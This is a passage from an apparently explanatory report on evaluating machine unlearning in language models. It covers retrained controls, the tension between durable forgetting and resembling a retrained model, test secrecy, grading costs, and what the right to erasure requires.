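The retrained model is the most useful control and the hardest to get, because unlearning is mainly needed when retraining is impractical. Thaker and colleagues suggest studying unlearning on fine-tuning data, where retraining is possible. A method that works on fine-tuning data may still fail on knowledge from pretraining, which appears in many documents.

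Making a model forget durably can conflict with making it resemble the retrained model. JensUn's unlearning is hard to undo with further training, but its "No idea" reveals that something was deleted, as any fixed refusal does. That hardly matters for hazardous knowledge, but when the information is about a private person, the company has to weigh the disclosure against the harm of an invented answer, which it can't do from test scores.

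Keeping test data secret also conflicts with tuning on it. Dorna and colleagues consider it legitimate to tune on the forget set, since the developer knows exactly what must be removed. That argument does not apply to retained knowledge, because the test questions sample far more knowledge than anyone could check. Keeping the data sealed requires a separate team or, as at SemEval, organizers who run every participant's code. The SemEval organizers had to modify almost every submission to make it work.

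The amount of grading grows quickly. In the protocol above, with five facts per person, just the forgetting tests for one candidate produce 90,000 replies (200 facts × 30 prompts × 5 runs × 3 versions of each model). Dorna and colleagues would reserve tests involving compression and further training for a final audit before release, which keeps routine testing manageable. That audit requires access to the weights, which an outside inspector may not have.

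### Deployed systems and regulators

All of this evidence comes from research models and prepared datasets. The largest models had 7 billion parameters in the SemEval competition, 8 billion in *Unlearning That Lasts* and 12 billion in *CALIBURN*, and none of the three reports results from a service that handles actual deletion requests. The SemEval biographies from Wikipedia come closest to a real case, because OLMo's original training data included them, but the organizers also fine-tuned the models to memorize them.

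The law offers little guidance on what results an unlearning method must achieve to pass. Singh and colleagues interpret the European right to erasure as a reason to count a fact as forgotten only if no prompt wording recovers it. The legal article requires the erasure of personal data, but it does not specify a test for a trained model, an acceptable rate of recovery, or a limit on the damage to the model's other knowledge and abilities.
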